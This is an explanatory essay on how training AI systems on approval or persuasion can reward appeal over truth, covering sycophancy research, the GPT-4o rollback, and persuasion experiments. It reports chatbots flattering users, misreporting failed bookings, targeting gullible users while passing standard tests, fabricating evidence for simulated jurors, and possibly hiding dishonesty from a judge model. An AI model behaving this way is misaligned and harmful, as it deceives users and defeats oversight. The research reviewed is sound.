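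The goal of a lullaby is to put a baby to sleep, so a parent who keeps the songs that do this will end up with good lullabies. There is hardly any gap between appeal and merit to exploit. Hero stories are similar if the audience wants only entertainment. Problems arise when people treat how moving a story is as a sign that it's true.

People get almost no feedback on many of their beliefs. The living can't check claims about the afterlife, and a villager who blames his neighbour's witchcraft for a dead cow can't find out whether the cow would have died anyway. According to Singh, people promote belief in divine punishment because they think it will make others behave better. Researchers still disagree about whether it does, and someone who tells his neighbours that the gods punish thieves can't easily tell whether the warning prevented any thefts.

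One commentator on Singh's article thought the theory would be most useful for studying modern culture, including addictive digital interfaces. These interfaces produce fast, plentiful feedback about users. A feed's designers learn within hours whether people stayed on the app, but much less about whether what they read was true. More feedback of this kind would improve the search for what appeals to people but do little to tie that appeal to merit. Much of culture developed by word of mouth, with nobody keeping count of what worked, which is a reason to doubt some people's hope that culture has already found most of the exploits such a search could turn up.

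## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A chatbot company can count its users' reactions every day, whereas a bloodletter could treat patients all his life without anyone keeping count of the results. By April 2025, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, who could give each answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. These ratings are plentiful, but they mostly show whether people liked an answer, not whether it was right.

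A chatbot starts as a language model that predicts text. Its developers then train it to give answers people prefer, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method is much like the one Meta used to train AdLlama, but with ratings instead of clicks. Paid raters compare pairs of answers to the same question, a program called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers the reward model scores highly.

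One result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found in data from the AI company Anthropic that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on a reward model sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement with the user. A rater who doesn't know the right answer has to rely on cues, and an answer that matches the rater's own beliefs will usually seem more reliable.

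### How training enlarges a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in a chatbot. A standard reward model gives each answer a score r, chosen so that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees to one that corrects it. The agreeing answer then scores 0.405 points higher. In an idealized version of the training,

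new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(β × 0.405)

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores, as opposed to keeping the chatbot close to the original model. If the original model agreed with the false belief 20% of the time, the trained one agrees 27% of the time at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10. The raters' preference was 60 to 40 throughout.

The original model's knowledge limits this effect. If it had agreed only 0.1% of the time, even β = 10 would raise that to about 5%. But a reward model that favours corrections on average doesn't always prevent agreement. A few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can dominate when optimization is strong enough, much as extreme appeal does in the heavy-tailed version of the small model at the start.

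Shapira and colleagues also derived a remedy that subtracts a penalty from the score of answers that agree with the user. In this example, a penalty of 0.405 would keep agreement at 20%. But users are often right, and a chatbot that avoids agreeing with them when they are is no improvement. In the researchers' experiments, gaps in reward were common and changed the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

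### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

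OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the update had introduced an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each useful-looking alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment, and nobody outside the company could verify it.

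The first account describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, while the second describes them as an addition. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, took the second account to mean that the company had never used the ratings as a reward before. He thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", although they were more concerned about its tone and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. The company's automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' concerns and released the model, but later called this the wrong decision.

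The trial had much the same flaw as Upworthy's headline tests. If a model has learned to please people, asking whether they are pleased can't reveal the problem, because the test measures what the training rewarded. The testers judged the model by how it ought to behave, so their vague unease was better evidence than the trial's good numbers.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and to let volunteers try some models early. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which should help with advice that people soon regret but not with flattery that they keep enjoying for years.

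### Manipulating only the users who reward it

A few months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied what happens when a language model is trained only on users' reactions, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and training until the ratings stopped improving.

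The model had already had safety training and behaved well almost everywhere at first, but within a few cycles it was behaving badly in all four settings:

- As a therapist, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because they rewarded support.
- As a booking assistant with a broken booking tool, it told users that their tickets were booked.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
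- When users asked about politics, it agreed with even their most extreme opinions.

In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

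Training a chatbot on users' ratings is riskier than training it on paid raters' ratings. A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so training can favour only tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves, so training can find tricks that work on only a few of them. Slot machines also do most of their harm to a minority, but they don't change their behaviour for vulnerable players.

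It also makes the harm hard to detect. If someone inspects 50 random conversations from a model that misbehaves only with 2% of users, there is a 36% chance that none involves one of those users. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the model trained with 2% gullible users and the original.

Attempts to fix the problem only partly worked. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about tickets and began discouraging people from travelling, for instance by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

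No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, particularly in the setting where users were unsure about a harmful act. Their argument, however, depends only on a small minority of real users rewarding bad advice, which seems likely enough. The results might be less extreme if a company trained a chatbot on a mixture of many reward signals.

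### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write computer programs, and asked real people to check the results. The checkers had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

The training made people more likely to approve the models' work but barely improved its accuracy. It also made mistakes harder to catch. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers before training and 65% after. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30% to 48%. The trained story model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more believable.

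Serious problems with this experiment weaken its evidence that training on approval produces sophistry. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the stories, so it judged each argument without being able to check whether the answer was right. The model being trained was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

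When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and also switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49%, about chance, to 72%. They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the part with human checkers. Wen's team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often lack information too. But their paper never mentions this choice, which probably made the effect much larger.

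In terms of the small model, the original reward model scored arguments almost entirely on appeal, so training could improve only appeal. Once the reward model had access to the story, being right became the easier way to earn a high score. Together, the two results suggest that training on approval can improve accuracy when the judge can check the answer, but becomes dangerous when the judge can't. Carroll, who with Williams also led the work on simulated users, still thinks that training on users' feedback creates a real incentive to mislead them, and the critique notes that this has happened in commercial products.

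### What flattering advice does to people

Personal advice is especially hard to check, because the chatbot hears only one side of the story. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 chatbots with people who answered the same requests for advice. The chatbots endorsed what the user had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did. They also endorsed 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

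The study's best-known figure is weaker evidence. On posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the chatbots sided with the writer 51% of the time. Because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict, every error counted as flattery, and a chatbot answering at random would have sided with the writer 50% of the time.

The researchers then measured the effects of such advice in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat some participants' behaviour as justified and other participants' behaviour as unjustified. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were about half a point less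 willing to apologize or make amends.

They also rated the flattering answers as 9% better and said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again. This is a problem for any company that hopes to learn from long-term use which answers are good. People described the flattering chatbot as objective and fair about as often as the critical one, so most evidently didn't notice the flattery. In another of the experiments, people rated the same advice lower when they believed it came from an AI instead of a person, but the advice influenced them just as much.

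The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so the one-point difference could come partly from the critical chatbot making people feel guilty. A balanced chatbot might differ less from the flattering one. People also reported what they intended to do, which may not be what they did. Even so, a single conversation clearly affected ordinary people, with no sign that they were unable to resist it.

### False beliefs in long conversations

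Some people have talked to a chatbot for weeks and come to believe they have made a great discovery or that the chatbot is conscious. *The New York Times* described one case in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours over three weeks discussing a mathematical theory with ChatGPT, which convinced him that the theory was revolutionary. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT kept reassuring him. He stopped believing in the theory after Google's chatbot, Gemini, told him it was almost certainly false.

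Asking a chatbot about the same idea repeatedly can make a user increasingly overconfident in it. Suppose he gives the idea a 1% chance of being true and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to approve of a true idea as a false one. If he treats each approval as new evidence, ten approvals will raise his estimate to 91%. This would be reasonable if the approvals came from ten independent experts. But if the chatbot approves of everything, its approvals are not evidence, and his estimate should still be 1%.

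Nobody has a good estimate of how often this happens. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 560,000 people if it had 800 million users. But the figure includes people who would have been ill anyway, and it leaves out people who believe something false and grandiose without seeming ill.

The dispute is about whether chatbots cause these beliefs or merely accompany them. Psychosis and mania existed long before chatbots, and people in a manic state may talk to a chatbot all night because they are manic. Journalists also pick out the most dramatic cases. But some of the people involved, like Brooks, had no known history of mental illness, and Cheng's experiments show that flattery can make ordinary people surer that they were right in a quarrel, though such overconfidence is far less extreme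 than a delusion.

A chatbot could also make a delusion worse without having started it. A friend who hears a strange theory every night will eventually object or stop listening, but a sycophantic chatbot will keep agreeing. This seems the most plausible explanation for many cases. Showing it would require following similar people who use chatbots in different ways, and it would be unethical to assign vulnerable people to a flattering chatbot.

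Chatbots seem to be more encouraging when people are struggling. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated conversations with five models and found encouragement in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% overall. Encouragement is often what a depressed person needs, so these figures don't measure sycophancy. The same encouragement would be harmful in response to a plan to stop taking medication.

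### What tests say about newer models

The sycophancy tests don't clearly show how the chatbots people use in late 2026 behave. Cheng's team tested the 11 models between March and August 2025, according to the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The models included GPT-5, so the problem had outlasted the GPT-4o episode. Companies have since released newer models, and the averages may not apply to them.

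A good score from a newer model would be encouraging, but many tests measure only whether it agrees with a false statement such as "Nice is the capital of France". A chatbot could correct that mistake and still tell a user that he was right to lie to his wife. The experiment with simulated users also shows that a model can pass standard tests while harming a small group. A better test would include long conversations with people who seem gullible or unwell, and compare the chatbot's advice to them with its advice to everyone else.

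## Arguments trained to persuade

Researchers measure persuasion, rather than approval, by asking people how strongly they agree with a statement before and after they talk to a chatbot that argues for it. Some have also used the change in belief as the score in a search over arguments, and their experiments are the most direct test of whether such a search finds exploits.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments with 76,977 British adults. Nineteen language models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers then compared people's agreement with that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The average effect across all the versions they tested was 9.4 percentage points. Reading a 200-word argument by GPT-4.5 moved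 people by 6.9 points, and talking to the model moved them by 3.6 points more.

### Picking the most persuasive reply

The search worked in three steps:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to change someone's mind, and recorded how far each person's opinion had moved.
2. They trained another version of GPT-4o, the scorer, to predict the change in a person's opinion from the conversation so far.
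3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 possible replies at each turn (20 in the last experiment), and the person saw only the one with the highest predicted effect.

If the candidates' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the average gain per reply is roughly

gain = r · s · e

where s is the standard deviation of the candidates' persuasiveness and r is the correlation between the scorer's predictions and the real effects. The last term, e, is how many standard deviations the best candidate lies above the average, which is about 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. Even 1,000 candidates would only double the gain from 12. A better scorer or more varied candidates could help more.

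The scorer added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for open models, which anyone can download and retrain, but only 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8 for commercial ones. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so the scorer has less variation to choose from. The largest improvement from persuasion training was 51%. The scorer raised a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with little money could therefore build a fairly persuasive system.

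Training a model to imitate successful conversations added almost nothing in these experiments, but Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They had 835 Americans read texts on divisive issues. Training a small model to imitate persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, compared with an earlier version trained only on conspiracy websites. Further training to favour the more persuasive of two arguments added 0.03. Hackenburg's scorer may have had more effect because it chose among fresh replies to a particular person, whereas Dalmiere's pairs came from an existing set of arguments. Dalmiere's experiment may also have been poor at detecting persuasion in general, since texts by GPT-4 did no better than neutral ones.

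### More claims and less accuracy

Hackenburg's team also tried eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, or 27%. Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values, or to listen at length before arguing, worked worse than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the person added only 0.4 points.

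Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers had another language model check 466,769 claims against the web, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (points) |
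|---|---|---|
| Scorer picks the reply (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Model imitates successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The instruction to provide facts similarly reduced accuracy. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time with this instruction and 78% with the others.

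Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that false claims were a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. Telling a large open model to use made-up information didn't make it more persuasive, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. More convincingly, persuasion didn't increase with the number of inaccurate claims once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

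They also looked at the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points on average and contained 22 claims instead of the usual 5.6. About 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall. Each conversation therefore had roughly six or seven false claims instead of one, but also about fifteen accurate ones instead of five, though even accurate claims can mislead if they all support the same side.

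### Debaters and canvassers

The performance of skilled people is a useful baseline for judging how large these effects are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer AI models with several groups of people in 18,978 typed conversations. The researchers told the AI to rely on information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025, and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

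| Persuaders | Preparation | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Two four-hour coaching sessions as well | 9.7 | 4.1 |

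The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let 43 of them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching apparently didn't help much, since their improvement was too small to be statistically significant. The 4.6-point lead comes from pooling several experiments. Compared with only the AI models tested alongside them, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching. The highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, about 4 below the AI.

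AI was also better at getting people to donate money. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. But the canvassers had to type, so they may have lost the advantages of a voice and a friendly face. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also much easier than signing up for a monthly donation.

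### Why the amount of information seems to matter

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly. In one version of the experiment, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

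This is hard to explain if the AI had found a hidden trigger, a phrase or pattern that changes minds almost regardless of content, because a trigger should fit into 55 words. The shorter messages also lowered people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how well the AI understood them and how enjoyable it was fell only about half as much. The number of claims also predicted persuasiveness among the human persuaders, so this link doesn't seem to be specific to AI.

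The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to the debaters' conversations, an increase of 54%, which implies that they made between four and five afterwards. They were as persuasive as the slowed-down AI, which made about 12. Each of a debater's claims was evidently more persuasive, perhaps because debaters are better at picking the claim that matters. Slowing the AI also changed the length and pace of its messages, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the claims.

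Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims would persuade more people. Each claim might add slightly to the overall effect, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. If each claim has a 5% chance of being that argument, 12 claims have a 46% chance of including it and 37 have an 85% chance. Both would be fairly respectable ways to change someone's mind if the claims were true.

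People might also take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case. The number would then be a cue like the size of an egg, and a language model can exaggerate it with almost no effort. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. So people may be responding to something other than merit, even without a hidden trigger.

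### When the conclusion is false

Conspiracy theories are a better test than most political issues of whether false claims help to persuade, because most conspiracy theories don't have plenty of true facts on both sides. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

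The table gives the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100 in three separate experiments with GPT-4o. Participants typically started near the middle of the scale.

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

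When the chatbot could lie, it was about as good at spreading a conspiracy theory as at debunking one. Requiring it to be accurate removed nearly two-thirds of its power to promote the theories but little of its power to debunk them. This is consistent with the evidence that false claims were only a by-product in political conversations. A model gains little from lying when it can find true facts for its side, but it soon runs out of them when arguing for a false theory.

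The accurate version still increased belief by 4.6 points, so carefully selected facts can mislead people too. A propagandist who controlled the chatbot would also leave the instruction out. The standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, despite its safeguards. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused.

The averages don't show that large shifts in belief were more common towards the truth. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. But people rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger, felt they had learned more from it, and trusted AI more afterwards. They had chosen theories they found somewhat believable, so they may have enjoyed hearing that they might be right.

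The false beliefs were easy to correct. After the experiment, the researchers revealed the deception and had a second chatbot rebut the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant who was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour reached 99% after talking to the standard model, then dropped to 10% after the correction. People who encounter a deceptive chatbot outside an experiment are much less likely to get such a prompt and thorough correction.

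### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. For the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among the 2,782 who answered questions about their political views, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

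Most of the change seems to fade quickly, while a small part lasts. If 40% of an effect survived each month, about 1% would be left after five months, but about 15% of the AI's effect was left after five to ten. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but a lasting effect of about two points is far smaller than the original result suggests.

People who talk to chatbots every day could have their opinions changed again before the effect of the last conversation has faded. Nobody has yet tested whether these effects add up over repeated conversations. These experiments also paid their participants, and outside a study many people probably wouldn't spend fifteen minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot.

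### Rewarding only the win

Choosing the best of 12 or 20 replies is a mild form of search because it doesn't change the model that writes them. Reinforcement learning can optimize replies much more strongly, but it needs a huge number of conversations, so researchers usually replace the human audience with language models.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In one variant, the model also learned to predict the simulated people's reasons.

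On social media, the trained model's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with the original model's posts, where 50% would be a tie, while the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. These changes sound more dramatic than they are when reported as a 7.5% gain in engagement and a 188.6% increase in disinformation. More than 95% of the trained model's posts still contained no disinformation. In one of the false posts, the model raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

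The other model's disinformation *fell* on the same task, from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though it also won more often. Disinformation is therefore not the only way to gain engagement. Still, harmful behaviour of some kind increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons between trained and untrained models, despite instructions to be truthful. (The paper's main result for elections combines one model's gain in votes with the other's rise in disinformation, although disinformation rose for both.)

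Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. Their setting was a set of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A small model acted as the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by a larger model. The juror reported its belief that it would convict, from 0 to 1, and apart from a small bonus for correct formatting,

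reward = final belief − starting belief

A stubborn juror started with a belief of 0.1 in the defendant's guilt. Before training, the smallest prosecutor model raised that belief by 0.49 on average. After 100 rounds of training, it raised it by 0.86, close to the maximum possible increase of 0.9. Over those rounds, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. For example, in an 1804 murder case that followed a ghost scare, a prosecutor claimed, without support in the evidence, that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing.

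Like fabrication, logical argument and anchoring (setting a reference point for later judgements) were associated with larger changes in the juror's belief across thousands of trials. But misrepresenting the evidence and pressing the juror to change its mind were among the strategies most strongly linked to success. The training could therefore reinforce whichever strategy was easiest to discover, honest or not.

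The audiences in both studies were models, and what works on a model may not work on a person. After training, Wei's prosecutors used phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which would probably sound odd to a human juror. Dezfouli's adversary was much less effective against a different kind of player from the one it had trained on. El and Zou tested one of their results with people, who preferred the trained model's sales pitches 56.2% of the time. This suggests some of what a model learns from a simulated audience works on real customers, but they didn't run a similar test for the election messages or the social media posts, and nobody ran one for Wei's prosecutors.

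### Penalties for dishonest strategies

Wei and colleagues tried several ways to keep the prosecutors honest. Listing the permitted and forbidden strategies and training on examples of honest persuasion both helped at first. But as long as the reward depended only on the juror's belief, the prosecutors soon returned to the forbidden strategies.

Changing the reward worked better. The researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of dishonest strategy a prosecutor used, so three kinds would cancel even the largest possible gain in belief. The penalty cut dishonest strategies per trial by more than half, but persuasion improved by only about 27% during training, compared with about 76% for the smallest prosecutor under the original reward. Combining the penalty with written guidance and examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model gave the best results. Dishonest strategies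 fell by 72% for the smaller prosecutor and 61% for the larger one, while persuasion improved by 31% and 49%, respectively.

The penalties reduced pressure and threats more than they reduced distortions of the evidence. One reason may be that they depended on how many kinds of dishonest strategy a prosecutor used, so a prosecutor that had already invented one fact could invent five more without a larger penalty. Another language model both played the juror and identified the dishonest strategies. Training against that model's judgments could teach a prosecutor to hide its dishonesty instead of giving it up.

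Some of the fabrications may have been mistakes rather than lies. When the researchers showed the prosecutors false claims from the trials and asked whether they were true, the trained models accepted more of them than the untrained ones did. So the researchers also trained the prosecutors to spot fabrications. The prosecutors became almost perfect at it, but they used about as many dishonest strategies as before, presumably because the reward for persuading the juror hadn't changed.

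## Why a bad argument can feel convincing

Wei's prosecutors could invent facts, but an invented fact persuades only someone who accepts it without checking. Nguyen's idea that a feeling of clarity can be faked may explain why people stop checking too soon.

### A feeling that ends inquiry

His account in *The Seductions of Clarity* has four steps:

1. People can't be sure they fully understand something without investigating it exhaustively, which they rarely have time to do.
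2. They therefore treat confusion as a reason to keep thinking and a feeling of clarity as a reason to move on.
3. Clarity often accompanies understanding, but people can have the feeling without the understanding.
4. Someone who can produce the feeling can therefore get people to stop thinking before they find the flaws.

Nguyen's *Hostile Epistemology* compares the feeling of clarity to the burn of a hard workout. The burn is a decent sign of useful exercise, but someone who trains only for the burn will rest too little and may end up less fit.

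Nguyen divides the feeling of clarity into two main parts: epiphany, the pleasure of seeing scattered facts suddenly fit together, and facility, the sense of being able to sort new cases, explain them and pass the explanation on. A manipulator only has to produce both for long enough that people stop inquiring. The manipulator can also drop any exception that spoils a neat explanation, much as Nguyen's unhealthy restaurant can ignore nutrition to make its food tastier.

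Nguyen points out that nobody has to intend this. A movement that repeats whichever slogans bring in members could end up with a seductively clear set of beliefs, much as a company that keeps whatever sells best can end up making junk food.

### Conspiracy theories and performance measures

Nguyen's first case is conspiracy theories. He draws on a study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who presented politics as a struggle between his own side and a network of malevolent elites. Listeners who accepted this could immediately explain almost any disagreement. A flat-Earth believer described a similar satisfaction, telling CNN that the universe had become "more manageable".

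Criticism can also strengthen such a system. If Limbaugh predicts that the media will call him a liar, and they do, his followers can count this as a success for his theory. They also enjoy how easily they can explain the criticism.

But a listener learns very little when the prediction comes true, because it would probably come true whether or not the broadcaster was honest. Suppose critics would accuse 90% of honest broadcasters of lying and 95% of dishonest ones. A listener who was 50% sure of the broadcaster's honesty should be about 49% sure after the accusation.

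*The Motivational Processes of Sense-Making* (2022) attributes the pleasure of explanations to a drive to make sense of things, similar to hunger. This drive rewards people for finding shorter descriptions of what they have seen. For example, the letters GNIKAMESNES are hard to remember until the reader notices that they spell "sensemaking" backwards. The chapter treats the mass appeal of conspiracy theories as this drive carried too far.

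By that standard, though, many conspiracy theories don't make much sense of anything. If eight events are equally likely, it takes three yes-or-no questions to find out which one happened. A theory that rules out six of them reduces that to one question, but you still need all three if the theory could explain every event equally well. Such a theory may still feel powerful to someone who applies it after the event.

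Nguyen's second case is the numbers that institutions use to measure themselves. A university where he once worked coded students' test scores as evidence for official learning outcomes. Its database passed the results up from courses to departments to the university's "core values", such as community. Entering a new batch of scores changed the figures at every level. This gave him a strong feeling that he understood how everything connected, whether or not multiple-choice tests are a good measure of values like community.

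He accepts that large organizations need numbers but objects to people using them where they fit badly. For example, students may start to judge their education by their grades, and scholars may start to judge their work by how often others cite it. This case is weaker evidence for his account than the first. A lecturer may use the official measures because the job requires it, and a student may care about grades because employers do, even if neither finds the numbers especially clarifying.

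### Repetition and ease

Nguyen calls his account a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical study. Psychologists have tested its simplest claim, that people take ease of understanding as a sign of truth.

Experimenters usually make a claim easier to understand by repeating it. Participants read a list of statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, and later rate how true a mixture of old and new statements seems. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. People rated repeated statements 0.37 standard deviations truer than new ones, after a correction for small studies' tendency to report large effects. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random repeated statement would be rated truer than a random new one about 60% of the time.

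Ease is a reasonable cue to whether an argument is sound. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. Familiarity is also useful when people hear more truths than falsehoods. Suppose there are 50 true and 50 false claims about a topic, and a person has heard 30 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. A familiar claim is then true 75% of the time and an unfamiliar one only 33% of the time. If a propagandist exposes the person to 20 more of the false claims, both figures become 50%, and familiarity no longer helps the person tell true claims from false ones.

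Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition made claims seem truer even to people who knew better, because they sometimes judged claims by how easy they were to process instead of consulting their memory. Knowledge seems to help more when something prompts people to use it. Warren (2019), in *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true*, describes research in which behaving like a fact-checker gave some protection. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* that repetition didn't make advertising claims seem truer when people concentrated on accuracy.

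Ye and colleagues also cite experiments in which an explicit "false" label removed the effect, and one in which it reversed for people who had learned to associate ease with falsehood. Repetition also doesn't reliably make extremely implausible claims more believable. These findings suggest a modest bias that people can partly correct if they have a reason to check.

But learned suspicion can be wrong. Nguyen avoids drinks with beautiful labels because he thinks companies good at marketing tend to neglect the drink. For years this made him miss an excellent local rye whiskey whose distiller had an artist in the family. He also expects marketers to respond to buyers like him by designing plain labels.

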